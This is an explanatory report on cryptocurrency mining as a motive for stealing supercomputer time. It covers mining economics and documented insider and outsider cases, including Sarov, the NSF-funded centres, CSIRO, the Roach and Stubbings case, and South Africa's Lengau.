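# Cryptocurrency mining as a motive for breaking into and misusing supercomputers

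## How does stolen computing power become money?

Cryptocurrency mining means running trial calculations that secure a digital currency's ledger, in return for new coins. Mining is legal, as CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, notes in its memo *A Cryptojacking campaign had disruptive impact* (2019). But it uses a lot of electricity and hardware, so some people mine on other people's machines without their consent, which is called cryptojacking. Cryptojacking is a form of compute theft, the use of someone else's computing time without permission, by either an insider or an intruder. The known cases on supercomputers and research machines range from employees of the Russian nuclear centre at Sarov to the intruders who took over AI clusters in 2025 and 2026.

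### What there is to steal

A cluster is a group of computers on a fast network that people use as one machine, and a supercomputer is a large cluster. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual layout. Users connect to a login node, which is in the only part of the system that connects directly to outside networks. The heavy work runs on compute nodes, of which there may be a handful or tens of thousands. Many compute nodes have GPUs, the type of processor that trains and runs most AI models. Users normally submit jobs to a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which decides whose work runs on which nodes and keeps a record of it. Inputs and results are kept in shared storage, often petabytes in size.

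This layout helps intruders as well as scientists. An ordinary account on a login node gives access, through the scheduler, to a very large number of processors. Depending on the configuration, an intruder who gains administrator rights on one compute node may also have them on all the other compute and storage machines. Guo and colleagues add that most operators put their resources into speed and have little left for security tools.

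A thief who breaks into a supercomputer can steal data or computing time. The data Guo and colleagues mention includes patient records, other personal information and intellectual property. An AI cluster also holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief can take all these files and use them elsewhere. A thief cannot take computing time away, so an hour on a thousand processors is worth something only to a person who has a use for it during that hour. Mining gives the thief such a use and turns the time into money.

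### From a guess to a coin

NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) describes the ledger that a cryptocurrency uses in place of a bank's accounts. A community of users shares the ledger, and under normal operation nobody can change a transaction once it is recorded. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, and mining determines who gets to add the next one.

The mining program, or miner, takes a candidate block, attaches a number to it and feeds both into a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. If the result starts with enough zeros, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes the attached number and tries again, since there is no better method than trial and error.

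Keysight's *Mining the Blockchain, Part III* (2018) gives a simplified example in which finding a hash with one leading zero takes 23 tries. Keysight writes its hashes using sixteen possible digits, so one leading zero would take 16 tries on average, two would take 256, and each further zero multiplies the average by 16. A real Bitcoin block from April 2018 had 18 leading zeros. The Bitcoin network was then making about 30 billion billion tries a second and took around ten minutes per block, or some 18,000 billion billion tries for each one.

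A block's difficulty is the number of zeros it needs. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains the scheme in binary notation, where each additional zero doubles the expected work. The currency's software keeps adjusting the difficulty so that blocks arrive at a steady pace however many machines take part. Additional machines therefore divide the same number of coins among more claimants rather than producing more coins.

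Each guess is independent of the others. This matters for theft because a mining program stopped after an hour has still earned an hour's income, whereas a climate simulation stopped halfway may be worthless. The processors also do not need to exchange data while they guess, so mining does not use the fast network that connects them and accounts for much of a cluster's cost.

Whoever finds a valid block collects the block reward through the block's first transaction, a payment that the finder writes to itself. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Mining Fees, Block Data, Block Headers, and Proof-of-Work*, this payment is a little over 25 bitcoin. The reward has since fallen to 3.125 bitcoin, and for Monero, a currency that will come up often, it is about 0.6 coins, according to a table by Legge on the website of the tax-software firm Koinly. The payment goes to a wallet, which holds the secret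 keys needed to spend coins recorded on the ledger, not the coins themselves. A thief therefore has to leave only a payment address, or sometimes just an account name, on the hijacked machine and can keep the keys elsewhere. An operator who shuts down the miner prevents further income but doesn't recover what the thief has already earned.

### The income formula

Because the coins per day are fixed and each try has the same chance, a machine's expected income depends on its share of all the trying:

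I = (h / H) × B × R × P

Here I is income per day, h is the machine's hash rate (the number of tries it makes per second), H is the hash rate of the whole network, B is the number of blocks per day, R is the number of coins per block, and P is the price of a coin, so B × R is the number of coins issued per day.

Monero's network adds a block about every two minutes, or 720 a day, and at 0.6 coins per block, miners earn a combined total of roughly 435 coins a day. Kryptex's *Bitmain Antminer X9*, a page from a mining pool's income calculator, put the daily revenue of a machine making one million tries a second at 0.08 coins, or $33.67, in mid-2026. These figures imply that the whole network made about 5.4 billion tries a second and that a coin was worth around $420. A fast desktop processor makes about 22,000 tries a second, according to CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm*, so it would bring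 in roughly 74 cents a day.

That average is misleading for a machine working alone, because on these numbers the desktop processor would find a block about once a year and earn nothing in between. A mining pool is a server that makes income steadier by combining the work of many machines and sharing out the reward. It gives its members a much easier target than the real one and counts each hit on the easy target as evidence of work done. When any member hits the real target, the pool divides the reward in proportion to those counts. Intruders use pools too. Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues studied mining gangs on cloud servers for the security company Trend Micro and reported in *A Floating Battleground* that the gangs joined public pools and in some cases private ones.

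An honest operator must subtract the cost of power and hardware from I, which usually leaves little. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, calculated this margin for Pearl, a coin mined mostly on GPUs. The network produced about 800 blocks a day with 2,674 coins in each, worth $1.63 million at $0.76 a coin. Basu put the cost of the roughly 320,000 GPUs behind it at $1.54 million a day, so the miners as a group were keeping about six cents of every dollar. A thin margin is to be expected, because people add machines for as long as mining pays, which raises H and shrinks everyone's share until the margin has nearly gone.

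A thief pays none of these costs and keeps all the income. Basu estimates that an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, earned about 20 cents' worth of Pearl an hour and cost about the same to rent. Someone renting the card would therefore roughly break even, while the full 20 cents would be profit for someone who had stolen the use of it.

Actual payouts can differ from estimates of this kind. Basu also mined Pearl for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, at a cost of about $5.70, and the pool paid out 1.25 coins. At the hourly rate in the same paper, the payout would have been at least five. Part of the gap may be because pools that pay according to recent work are slow to pay newcomers. But the formula also gives an expected value, and a short run can fall well below it.

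### Why the coin matters

Some coins are not worth mining on a stolen cluster, and Bitcoin is the best-known example. Bitcoin miners use special-purpose chips that only compute Bitcoin's hash function. These chips make H so large that any general-purpose processor's share, h / H, is practically zero. A GPU's share is also too small to be worthwhile. CoinShares' *Beyond Bitcoin* explains that this is why GPUs left idle when Ethereum, once the main currency for GPU miners, stopped using mining in 2022 could not profitably switch to Bitcoin.

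Monero, by contrast, is designed to be mined on ordinary processors. Its algorithm, RandomX, generates a small random program for every try and runs it against two gigabytes of data. Ordinary processors are good at such varied work and specialised chips are not. Even a powerful GPU does badly. CoinCalculators gives an RTX 4090 about 5,500 tries a second, a quarter of the desktop processor's rate. According to the cryptocurrency site CoinPro, Monero's developers wanted mining to stay spread among many people because a few large mining centres are easy to locate and shut down. This unintentionally lets intruders earn money from a university's compute nodes or anybody's unguarded web server. Monero transactions are also hard to trace, which crypto.news' *Over 800k servers at risk from new cryptojacking malware exploiting PostgreSQL* gives as the reason intruders favour it. Either property would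 attract a thief, and it is difficult to say which matters more.

The chip maker Bitmain has built a special-purpose Monero machine, the Antminer X9, that threatens the advantage of ordinary processors. MillionMiner's *Bitmain Antminer X9 1MH* offered it for delivery from July 2026. The seller claims that one machine matches 100 to 125 high-end processors, but CoinCalculators' figure for a desktop processor implies a number closer to 45. The preprint *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero* examines RandomX v2, a revised algorithm meant to defend against such machines, and CoinPro quotes a prediction that Bitmain will optimise again. If the machines spread, they will raise H and lower what a stolen processor earns. Honest miners who use processors would quit before thieves do, because they pay for their electricity.

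The profitability of GPU mining has changed more than once. After Ethereum stopped using mining, its miners moved to smaller coins. CoinShares reports that the hash rate of one of them, Ethereum Classic, rose from 26 to 236 trillion tries a second. By the formula, a ninefold increase in H cuts each card's earnings to a ninth if the coin's price stays the same. Within a day of Ethereum's change, the mining executive Ben Gagnon wrote that "GPU #mining is dead," in a post that The Block quotes in *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*.

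Pearl revived GPU mining, at least for a time. The coin launched in April 2026, and its trial calculation is built on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI models and is what AI GPUs do fastest. Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* found a top consumer card listed at about $33.80 a day in revenue, with returns already dropping quickly as more miners arrived. The price has swung widely since then. Basu used a price of $0.76 in June, and it was $1.79 on 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026). At the June price, Basu's table shows an H100, a standard data-centre GPU for AI, earning about $1.63 an hour against a rent of $1.50.

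Few legitimate miners would use such an expensive card for such a thin margin, and under 4 percent of the 8,012 machines that Basu examined in one pool mined at data-centre speeds. An intruder on an AI cluster pays no rent and can use the whole machine. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes malware that got in through Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across a cluster's machines. The malware carried one miner for ordinary processors and another for GPUs.

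### Why thieves mine, and what it costs them

Mined coins are easier to sell than most stolen goods because they trade on an open market at a published price, and the thief doesn't need to know what the cluster was used for. A thief with a hospital's research data has to work out what it is, who would want it and how to approach them. Someone who encrypts the files and demands a ransom has to negotiate with the victim. Stolen model weights are valuable only to people who have the hardware to run them, or who know somebody who does. Fuentes and colleagues call mining at the owner's expense "a license to print money". They observe that even a few hours of access can be profitable, while data theft usually takes longer to pay off, and that rival gangs remove each other's miners from the same servers to get those hours.

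The evidence comes from ordinary cloud servers. Each one earns very little, so a gang has to break into many of them. A thief targeting a cluster needs only one break-in, because the processors are already in one place behind one login. The same reasoning applies to an employee who has a valid account and does not pay for the electricity.

Intruders can combine mining with other ways of making money. Fuentes and colleagues describe criminals who break into servers to sell access to them, and who mine on them while waiting for a buyer. The buyer typically wants to demand a ransom or steal data.

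The main drawback of mining is that it takes time. It brings in money only while the software runs, whereas stolen files keep their value after the intruder loses access. Because the income accrues by the day, earning a large sum requires either an enormous machine or weeks of heavy load on a system that its rightful users are queuing for. The mining software leaves traces throughout. According to CERT-EU, intruders often limit its processor use to avoid notice, but halving the hash rate halves the income, and even slow mining software has to keep reporting to its pool over a network that the victim can monitor.

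## What happened when staff mined on their own institutions' supercomputers?

Some people who mined on supercomputers already had access because they worked at the institution or had an account for their research. The best-known case was at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Russian court sent one engineer to a penal colony. The other cases were in the United States and Australia, and no one is known to have gone to prison for them.

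### The Sarov nuclear centre

Sarov is a closed city about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Its nuclear centre, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Experimental Physics, produced the first Soviet nuclear weapon in 1949. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*, the institute has some of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, on a network with no internet connection.

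On 9 February 2018 the institute announced "an attempt at unauthorized use" of its equipment for personal needs, "including so-called mining". It did not say when this happened or how many people took part. It said that investigators had opened a criminal case, and that such attempts were now frequent at Russian companies with a lot of computing power. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had detained two engineers, according to *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018), a notice from the law firm YUST.

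The institute would not name the charges. Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* (2018) relayed a report by Mash, a Telegram channel with ties to the tabloid press, that the two engineers faced charges of treason, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It seems that either the report was wrong or prosecutors dropped the idea, because reports of the later convictions do not mention treason. Igor Pastukhov, a lawyer at YUST, told the newspaper Kommersant that mining itself carried no criminal penalty, but that the engineers might be held responsible for causing property damage.

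The Sarov city court sentenced three employees in the autumn of 2019. On 17 September it convicted Denis Baykov of illegally accessing computer information and violating the rules for operating computers, and fined him 450,000 roubles, or about $7,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). In mid-October the court gave Andrei Shatokhin a suspended sentence of four years. About a week later Andrei Rybkin received the heaviest sentence, three years and three months in a penal colony, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The court convicted Rybkin of the same two offences as Baykov and also of spreading a computer virus, which may be why he alone went to prison. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies*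 gives his term as three years and reports that he was also fined 200,000 roubles and that the other two men were fined too.

The news agency Interfax, citing court materials, dated the mining to May–September 2017 and put the damage to the institute at $17,700. Meduza reported "more than a million rubles ($15,605)". These are probably the same sum, since $17,700 was about 1.13 million roubles at the time and Meduza's dollar figure equals exactly one million. None of these reports explains how the institute calculated its loss.

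It is harder to establish which computers the men used. Early press reports described a supercomputer. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reports that the engineers were caught after they connected it to the internet. RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'* traces this story to Mash, which attributed it to the institute's press service. According to Mash, the centre's security staff received an alert when an employee tried to connect the computer. The Moscow Times later reported that the institute's supercomputer ran at one petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second.

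Reports of the court case describe a more modest operation. According to Interfax's summary of the court materials, the group worked mostly at night, on computers that nobody was using. Meduza reports that the court's press service said Rybkin and his two colleagues mined on unused work computers through the institute's local network.

The court version has better support because it comes from people who had the case file and includes dates and times of day. It also fits the institute's first statements, which did not mention a supercomputer. The institute's press service told the BBC about an attempt to use "computer facilities for private purposes", as quoted by Morris (2018) in Fortune, and Interfax's report that week used the phrase "office computing resources", according to The Hacker News (2018). But the court's press service also told RIA Novosti that Baykov had tried to mine on one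 of the supercomputers, if The Moscow Times' paraphrase is accurate. The men may have used office machines for months and then tried a supercomputer, or journalists may have repeated the supercomputer detail from earlier stories.

Nobody has published what the men earned. Alexei Kovalyov, a defence lawyer, told the television channel RT that his clients had written special software to avoid detection and had mined some Bitcoins before getting caught, but he gave no amount. By 2017 special-purpose chips dominated Bitcoin mining, so mining it on office computers at night for a few months would have earned next to nothing. Either the men made almost no money or they were mining another coin that the press called Bitcoin.

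### Two American clusters

The US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for supercomputers that researchers at many universities use. Its Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG), which investigates misuse of the agency's money, looked into a researcher who had mined on two of them. NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) explains how the two centres found him.

Staff at one centre noticed odd behaviour in a researcher's account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and tried to find out whether someone had taken over the account. The researcher told them he had started the processes himself as part of his research. When the staff worked out that the processes were mining Bitcoin, they alerted the other NSF-funded centres. A second centre then found mining under his account too, started from his home and office computers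 in another state. Both centres froze his account and those of his whole research group. His home institution checked its own machines and found he had been mining Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, on them.

He had mined about 78 bitcoins, using computing time that cost more than $152,000. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) valued the coins at only $8,000 to $10,000. By then he said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both universities noted that he might have tried to hide the mining, for instance by accessing one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe.

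NSF suspended the researcher, which cut him off from funding across the federal government while the investigation continued. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) then recommended barring him for three years and recovering the cost of the computing. NSF instead accepted an agreement in which he would stay away from federal funding for 18 months and do 100 hours of community service.

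NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records that the government kept the coins and auctioned them years later. The sale returned almost $820,000 to NSF, or about $10,500 a coin, whereas the valuation in the March 2014 report works out at between $100 and $130 a coin. NSF got back more than five times what the stolen computing time had cost. This was luck, but it means an insider's gain can depend less on the machine than on when the coins are sold.

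A smaller case came to light at Harvard in 2014. James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing, emailed users of the university's Odyssey cluster that someone had set up an operation on it to mine dogecoin, a derivative of Bitcoin. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes the email as saying that the operation was "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". The person permanently lost access to all of the university's research computing facilities. Cuff and his colleagues declined to identify the person or discuss the incident further.

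The only estimate of the proceeds is a guess by Timothy Peterson, a Harvard postdoctoral researcher who had invested in dogecoin. He thought several days of mining could have brought in hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars. At the time, a dogecoin was worth about an eighth of a cent, so even $1,000 would have meant more than 800,000 coins. David Simmons-Duffin, a physicist with a Harvard doctorate, told the paper that a typical job on Odyssey could produce as much data in eight hours as a personal computer would in a year. That is roughly the output of 1,100 such computers running side by side. Anyone who wanted to mine a lot of dogecoin had a reason to hurry because, as Peterson pointed out, the mining reward was about to fall by half that week and people expected the price to double soon afterwards.

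### Australia's research agency and weather bureau

The best-documented insider case is from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In January 2018 it hired an IT contractor to work on data archiving and software support, and gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. He mined for just over a month, and police searched his home in March, so he must have started within weeks of being hired.

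The court heard that a CSIRO IT contractor had installed and run 2,903 command scripts and a program called Claymore Dual Miner on the agency's two high-performance computers. He earned A$9,422 in Ethereum and Monero, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. CSIRO estimated that the reduced capacity for other users' work had cost it A$76,668. Those users included the Royal Australian Navy and a heart research institute. Climate modelling and pulsar data analysis were among the work that lost computing time, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020).

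CSIRO noticed something seriously slowing its systems and reported it to the police at once. The contractor admitted what he had done almost as soon as the police searched his home. He later pleaded guilty to modifying data without authorisation so as to cause impairment, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison. The magistrate, Erin Kennedy, accepted that he was very sorry and had done no permanent damage, but she called his conduct reckless on such a complex system and said, "Who knows what could have happened". In September 2020 she sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

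Federal police searched the Bureau of Meteorology's headquarters in Melbourne on 28 February 2018, days before they searched the contractor's home. They questioned two IT staff about mining on the bureau's computers, according to an ABC News report that also ran as The New Daily's *Weather bureau staff investigated over cryptocurrency operation* (2018). At least one of the two later went on leave. Police confirmed the search to the technology site iTnews and said they had not charged anyone (*BoM IT staffers questioned by police over cryptocurrency mining*, 2018). The bureau's director, Andrew Johnson, later told a Senate hearing that the inquiry had been going on for a considerable time before the police decided to act, according to SBS's *Weather bureau hit by two Bitcoin scams*. It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

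This may not be a supercomputer case, since Gizmodo Australia reported that the two employees had not used the bureau's Cray supercomputer. Chris Berg, a blockchain researcher at RMIT University, told ABC News that they might have wanted the bureau's fast computers or just somebody else to pay for the electricity. Mining at any large office would shift the electricity bill to the employer. An ABC employee came under investigation in 2011 for mining Bitcoin on the broadcaster's network, according to Computerworld Australia.

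### What lawful access changes

In the American case, the researcher never faced trial, in large part because he had a right to log in to the account he used. His mining broke the rules of both centres, but NSF OIG decided that it did not have enough evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution, and it had not been able to establish criminal intent.

Australian prosecutors avoided this difficulty by charging the CSIRO contractor over what he had changed on the machines rather than how he got in. A Russian court convicted the Sarov engineers of illegal access even though they worked at the facility. According to Meduza, one of Rybkin's offences was using his professional position to gain illegal access, so his job seems to have counted against him.

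The penalties have little to do with the losses. The most expensive case, at over $152,000, led to community service, while the least expensive case whose cost is public led to a sentence in a penal colony. That case happened at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which probably affected the sentence a good deal.

A valid account also helps hide mining at first, because researchers often run heavy jobs at night and on weekends. If the operators call, the user can say that the job is research, as the NSF-funded researcher did. But the account is tied to a named user, so the second centre knew whom to look for, and both centres could end the mining by freezing accounts. Operators who find an intruder's miner don't know who put it there or what else that person may have left behind.

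Only the Sarov case involved mining on idle machines, which an employee might argue does no harm, and even there the institute claimed damages. The CSIRO contractor slowed down other people's research, the Harvard operation used significant resources, and the NSF-funded researcher used computing time that belonged to other projects. Mining on idle machines is less likely to draw complaints, because no other user is waiting for them. The Sarov group kept going for about five months, while the CSIRO contractor lasted little more than one. That difference is what one would expect, though two cases cannot prove much.

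The gains were small in every case with a known figure, at least at the prices of the time. That may be partly because these cases include only people who were caught. An employee who mined modestly on idle machines and then stopped would not appear in any court file. All of the cases also date from 2011 to 2018, before the large AI clusters of the 2020s, where a single account can use much more computing power.

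Insider cases are useful evidence about motive because investigators could question the person. The CSIRO contractor pleaded guilty to a scheme that earned him money, and there is little reason to suspect another motive. The NSF-funded researcher never accepted that he was mining for profit. He said he was running tests, which is hard to reconcile with mining on three institutions' machines. At Harvard, the contest may have been as much of an attraction as the coins. These cases are weak evidence of what outsiders want. Employees can already read the files their jobs require without breaking in, so their mining does not show that they found the data worthless.

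### Would an air gap or a stricter login have stopped them?

The supercomputers at Sarov already had an air gap: nothing connected their network to the internet. Someone can still run a mining program behind an air gap, but the program should not be able to earn anything. Every trial builds on the latest block, so the miner has to receive new blocks as they appear and send out a valid result before another miner does. A new Bitcoin block arrives about every ten minutes, which is too often for someone to carry the data back and forth on a memory stick, so the miner needs a live connection. A very slow one is enough, and someone who works in the building could supply it with a phone.

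If Mash's account is correct, the air gap worked at Sarov, because the attempt to bridge it alerted the security staff. But if the defence lawyer is also right that the men had already mined some coins, they had either bridged the gap earlier or used machines that were not behind it. The unused work computers in the court's version could have been on a less isolated network than the supercomputers. It is unclear from the published reports how the men mined those coins.

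Most research clusters could not use an air gap, since their users log in from other cities and countries. Stricter logins would not have helped either. A password or a second factor, such as a code on a phone, confirms that the person logging in owns the account. In the NSF case the owner himself was logging in, though the centre first worried that somebody had taken over his account.

Limits on what an account can do once its owner has logged in look more promising. The CSIRO contractor's job was data archiving and software support, which may not have required the ability to run thousands of scripts on two supercomputers, though support staff often need broad rights to test and repair things. An operator can also restrict outgoing connections. At the first NSF-funded centre, the researcher's account could keep a connection open to a site abroad. Blocking such connections would have forced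 him to find another route, but that might not have been difficult, because a user who can log in from home can usually pass a mining pool's short messages through the same session.

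## How have outsiders mined on university and national supercomputers?

Outsiders have to break in before they can mine, and they can't pass off a heavy job to the operators as their own research. The most detailed account of how they might do this comes from a US case against two Canadians, Ryan Roach and Mathiew Stubbings, which has not gone to trial. In South Africa, a government minister has confirmed that intruders put mining malware on the national supercomputer, Lengau, in May 2026, but has said much less about how they did it.

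### The case against Roach and Stubbings

Roach, 35, is from Saskatoon and Stubbings, 41, is from Ontario. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted them in April 2022 over break-ins at four or more American universities, in New York, Tennessee, North Carolina and Massachusetts. Canada extradited Roach on 28 October 2026. The Justice Department announced the case on 3 November, when he appeared in federal court in Rochester, New York, but it has not named the universities.

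Greig (2026) reports in *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools* that the alleged scheme ran from June 2016 to December 2019. Greig lists three charges: conspiracy to obtain information from a protected computer and to damage one, obtaining such information, and intentional damage. In US law, a "protected computer" is practically any computer connected to the internet. If convicted, the men face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and would forfeit their equipment and anything they earned.

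Prosecutors say the two men looked for American educational institutions that had supercomputers, then researched weaknesses in those institutions' networks. They used false names to rent virtual private servers, which are shares of a machine in somebody else's data centre, in Europe and the United States. Working through a rented server hides an intruder's own address from the victim.

Greig also quotes an allegation that they hid their identities by using a server and compromised computers belonging to another victim. If that victim was another university, this would have worked especially well, because researchers often log in to clusters from other campuses, and such a connection looks more ordinary than one from a commercial hosting company.

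Once inside, the men allegedly installed a rootkit, software that hides itself and other programs from a machine's operators, and stole users' login details. *Former IT Consultant Pleads Guilty In Computer Fraud Scheme* (2026), a news digest from the security company ImmuniWeb, also mentions a keylogger, which records what people type, including passwords. It puts the number of logins stolen from the New York institution at more than 1,900, but that number is less certain than the rest because it is second-hand and does not appear in the news reports on the indictment.

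Stolen logins would help someone who wanted to mine, because they give an outsider the same cover as an insider. If the operators freeze one account, the intruder can move to the next. Many researchers have accounts on several clusters and reuse their passwords, so logins from one university may work at another. But logins are just as useful to someone who wants to read files, so their theft alone doesn't establish the intruder's motive.

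It is hard to tell how much computing power the men allegedly used. Greig reports that, according to the indictment, ten computers were running mining software at the peak. Ten single compute nodes would be a tiny part of most supercomputers. But in a passage quoted by Kapko, the indictment also alleges that at least one supercomputer mined for the men and that its owner lost the use of "much of the supercomputer's processing speed and power". Prosecutors may be counting a whole cluster as one computer, or the ten machines may have been a large part of a small cluster.

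The coin was Electroneum, according to *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial* (MacLean, 2026). Its developers built it from Monero's code, and at first people could mine it on ordinary processors, which most university clusters have in large numbers. But Electroneum only launched in late 2017, more than a year after the alleged scheme began. If the dates are right, the men spent that first year mining another coin or not mining at all. They might have been collecting logins and looking for suitable machines, or they might have had a different purpose at first, but the published allegations don't cover this.

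Officials have not said how much the men mined. The only public figure for losses is an estimated repair cost of over $300,000 for one of the supercomputers, which MacLean attributes to Grant Currie, the Saskatoon judge who approved the extradition. That is about twice the value of the computing time that the NSF-funded researcher used. A rootkit changes the system that operators would use to look for it, so they cannot trust what the machine reports. The usual remedy is to wipe the affected machines, reinstall everything and have every user choose a new password.

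### What Roach says

Roach denies taking part in the scheme. He told the Canadian court that he and Stubbings had worked together on unrelated business, and that Stubbings had access to the servers used in the attacks. He says he learned of the break-ins only once they were under way, and then went online to find out what Stubbings was doing.

Currie noted that US investigators had evidence from Google search history that Roach had researched security weaknesses in the target computers. Roach replies that he only began looking up high-performance computing at one of the institutions during the attack. If he is right, he is less likely to have helped choose that target, as alleged, but he could still have joined the attack partway through.

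Currie thought Stubbings appeared to be the principal actor. But an extradition judge decides whether there is enough evidence to justify a trial, not whether anyone is guilty. Roach is in custody in the United States until a detention hearing on 7 January 2027, and Stubbings is still contesting extradition in Ontario.

Cases against outsiders avoid the legal problem that ended the NSF investigation, because nobody can argue that an intruder had a right to log in, but they are much slower. The CSIRO contractor was sentenced less than three years after he began mining. Roach first appeared in an American court almost seven years after the alleged scheme ended and more than four years after his indictment.

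This delay has distorted the public history of supercomputer mining. When intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe in May 2020, some press reports called it the first time outsiders, rather than employees, had mined on such machines. If the American charges are true, outsiders had already done so by December 2019. Reporters could not have known this in 2020, because the indictment came two years later. There could well be other early cases that never reached court, especially as universities seldom have a reason to publicise a break-in.

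### South Africa's Lengau

At the end of May 2026, intruders got into parts of Lengau, a supercomputer belonging to South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing. Lengau dates from 2016 and has more than 32,000 processor cores, which researchers use for bioinformatics and other scientific and industrial work.

Thembinkosi Mjadu, an opposition member of parliament, asked what technical and governance failures had allowed the breach of South Africa's supercomputer. Science minister Blade Nzimande replied in writing that it had involved unauthorised access to some components and the deployment of cryptocurrency-mining malware (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*).

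Nzimande blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". He wrote that some components were ageing or technically constrained, and that others were no longer fully supported by their original vendors. This is a plausible cause, because any flaw discovered after a vendor stops issuing security updates stays open, and anyone can read about it. Operators of an old cluster often can't install newer software, because the drivers, the shared storage and the scientists' own programs may depend on the old version.

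But age is probably not the whole explanation. The centre's repair programme includes reviews of user accounts, tighter control of administrator rights, better separation of networks and a better process for installing updates. Operators can do most of this on an old machine too. Nzimande also promised changes to speed up the response to such incidents and give executives a clearer view of them, which suggests that news of this one spread slowly. He did not identify the flaw the intruders used or say how long it had been open.

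Nzimande said the incident was confined to part of the supercomputing environment and did not compromise the whole national research network. In the passages Mzekandaba quotes, he does not say how long the miner ran, how long any part of Lengau was offline or whether the intruders copied any data. They could still have copied files from the machines they reached.

Nzimande also did not say who was responsible. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, which runs the centre, has opened an internal accountability review that will follow "labour-related due processes", so staff may face discipline. Any discipline could be for neglecting the system, and nothing Nzimande wrote suggests that the miner was an employee. The phrase "unauthorised access" suggests an outsider but doesn't rule out an employee, since the Sarov court used similar words about engineers who worked at the facility.

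The council brought in cyber security specialists from its defence and security division to help with the forensic work. When Mjadu asked whether independently audited security upgrades were in place, Nzimande answered that independent checks were under way. So in August, three months after the breach, the centre could not yet show that its repairs worked.

### The shutdown at St Francis Xavier

In November 2018, St Francis Xavier University in Canada disabled all its network systems to stop an automated mining attack while it worked out the scope of the problem, according to a CERT-EU memo. The memo does not mention a supercomputer, so the attack probably hit ordinary campus machines.

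The case is still a useful comparison because the university's own response caused much of the disruption. A miner slows a machine down, but the university turned everything off because it did not know how far the intruders had got. It could not just freeze a few accounts, as the NSF-funded centres had done, because the intruders were unknown.

A shutdown is more reasonable when mining malware spreads by itself. CERT-EU describes WannaMine, which spreads between Windows computers through the same flaw as WannaCry, the worm that encrypted files around the world in 2017. One victim told the security company CrowdStrike that WannaMine had made nearly all of its systems unusable. Infected machines can reinfect those that have been cleaned, so disconnecting them all may be the quickest way to stop the malware. It is not clear whether the malware at St Francis Xavier spread by itself.

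### How the break-ins compare

The intruders seem to have chosen their targets differently. Prosecutors describe Roach and Stubbings as looking specifically for supercomputers, while an automated attack like the one at St Francis Xavier usually infects any machine it can. Lengau could have been targeted deliberately or found by chance. A program trying a known flaw on every address it could reach might have found an outdated login node without the attacker knowing that there was a supercomputer behind it.

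The American case apparently lasted far longer than any insider case with known dates, at three and a half years compared with about five months at Sarov. But that period covers at least four universities, and the mining at each may have been much shorter. ImmuniWeb dates the attack on the New York institution, and similar attacks on two others, to 2017.

There is even less information about how the victims noticed. None of the published accounts of the three outsider cases explains what first exposed the intruders, whereas staff at CSIRO and at the first of the NSF-funded centres saw something odd and followed it up. The planned improvements at Lengau include monitoring for abnormal computing loads and suspicious logins. The centre may have monitored these too little before, although organisations often promise better monitoring after a breach whatever the cause.

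Login theft can be easier to notice than mining, as an attack on the Japanese lens maker Hoya shows. In early 2019, malware that steals logins infected about 100 of the company's computers, mainly at a plant in Thailand. CERT-EU reports that the malware put so much load on a server that staff soon found it, and that Hoya blocked an attempt to start mining. Output at two facilities still fell to around 40 percent of normal. Hoya believed the thieves wanted the logins for mining.

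Only in the American case has anyone publicly alleged that the intruders took something besides computing time. Prosecutors say Roach and Stubbings copied stolen data to servers they controlled. The reports mention login details but no research files, so the allegedly stolen data may have been only logins.

Another supercomputer break-in of 2026 began in a similar way, but nobody has publicly linked it to mining. In November hackers planted malware on Fugaku, a Japanese machine with 7.6 million cores that was once the fastest in the world, and stole the credentials of more than 4,500 users. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, took it offline and did not yet know what had left its network. The intruders could have been preparing to mine, or looking for the researchers' data or access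 to other institutions.

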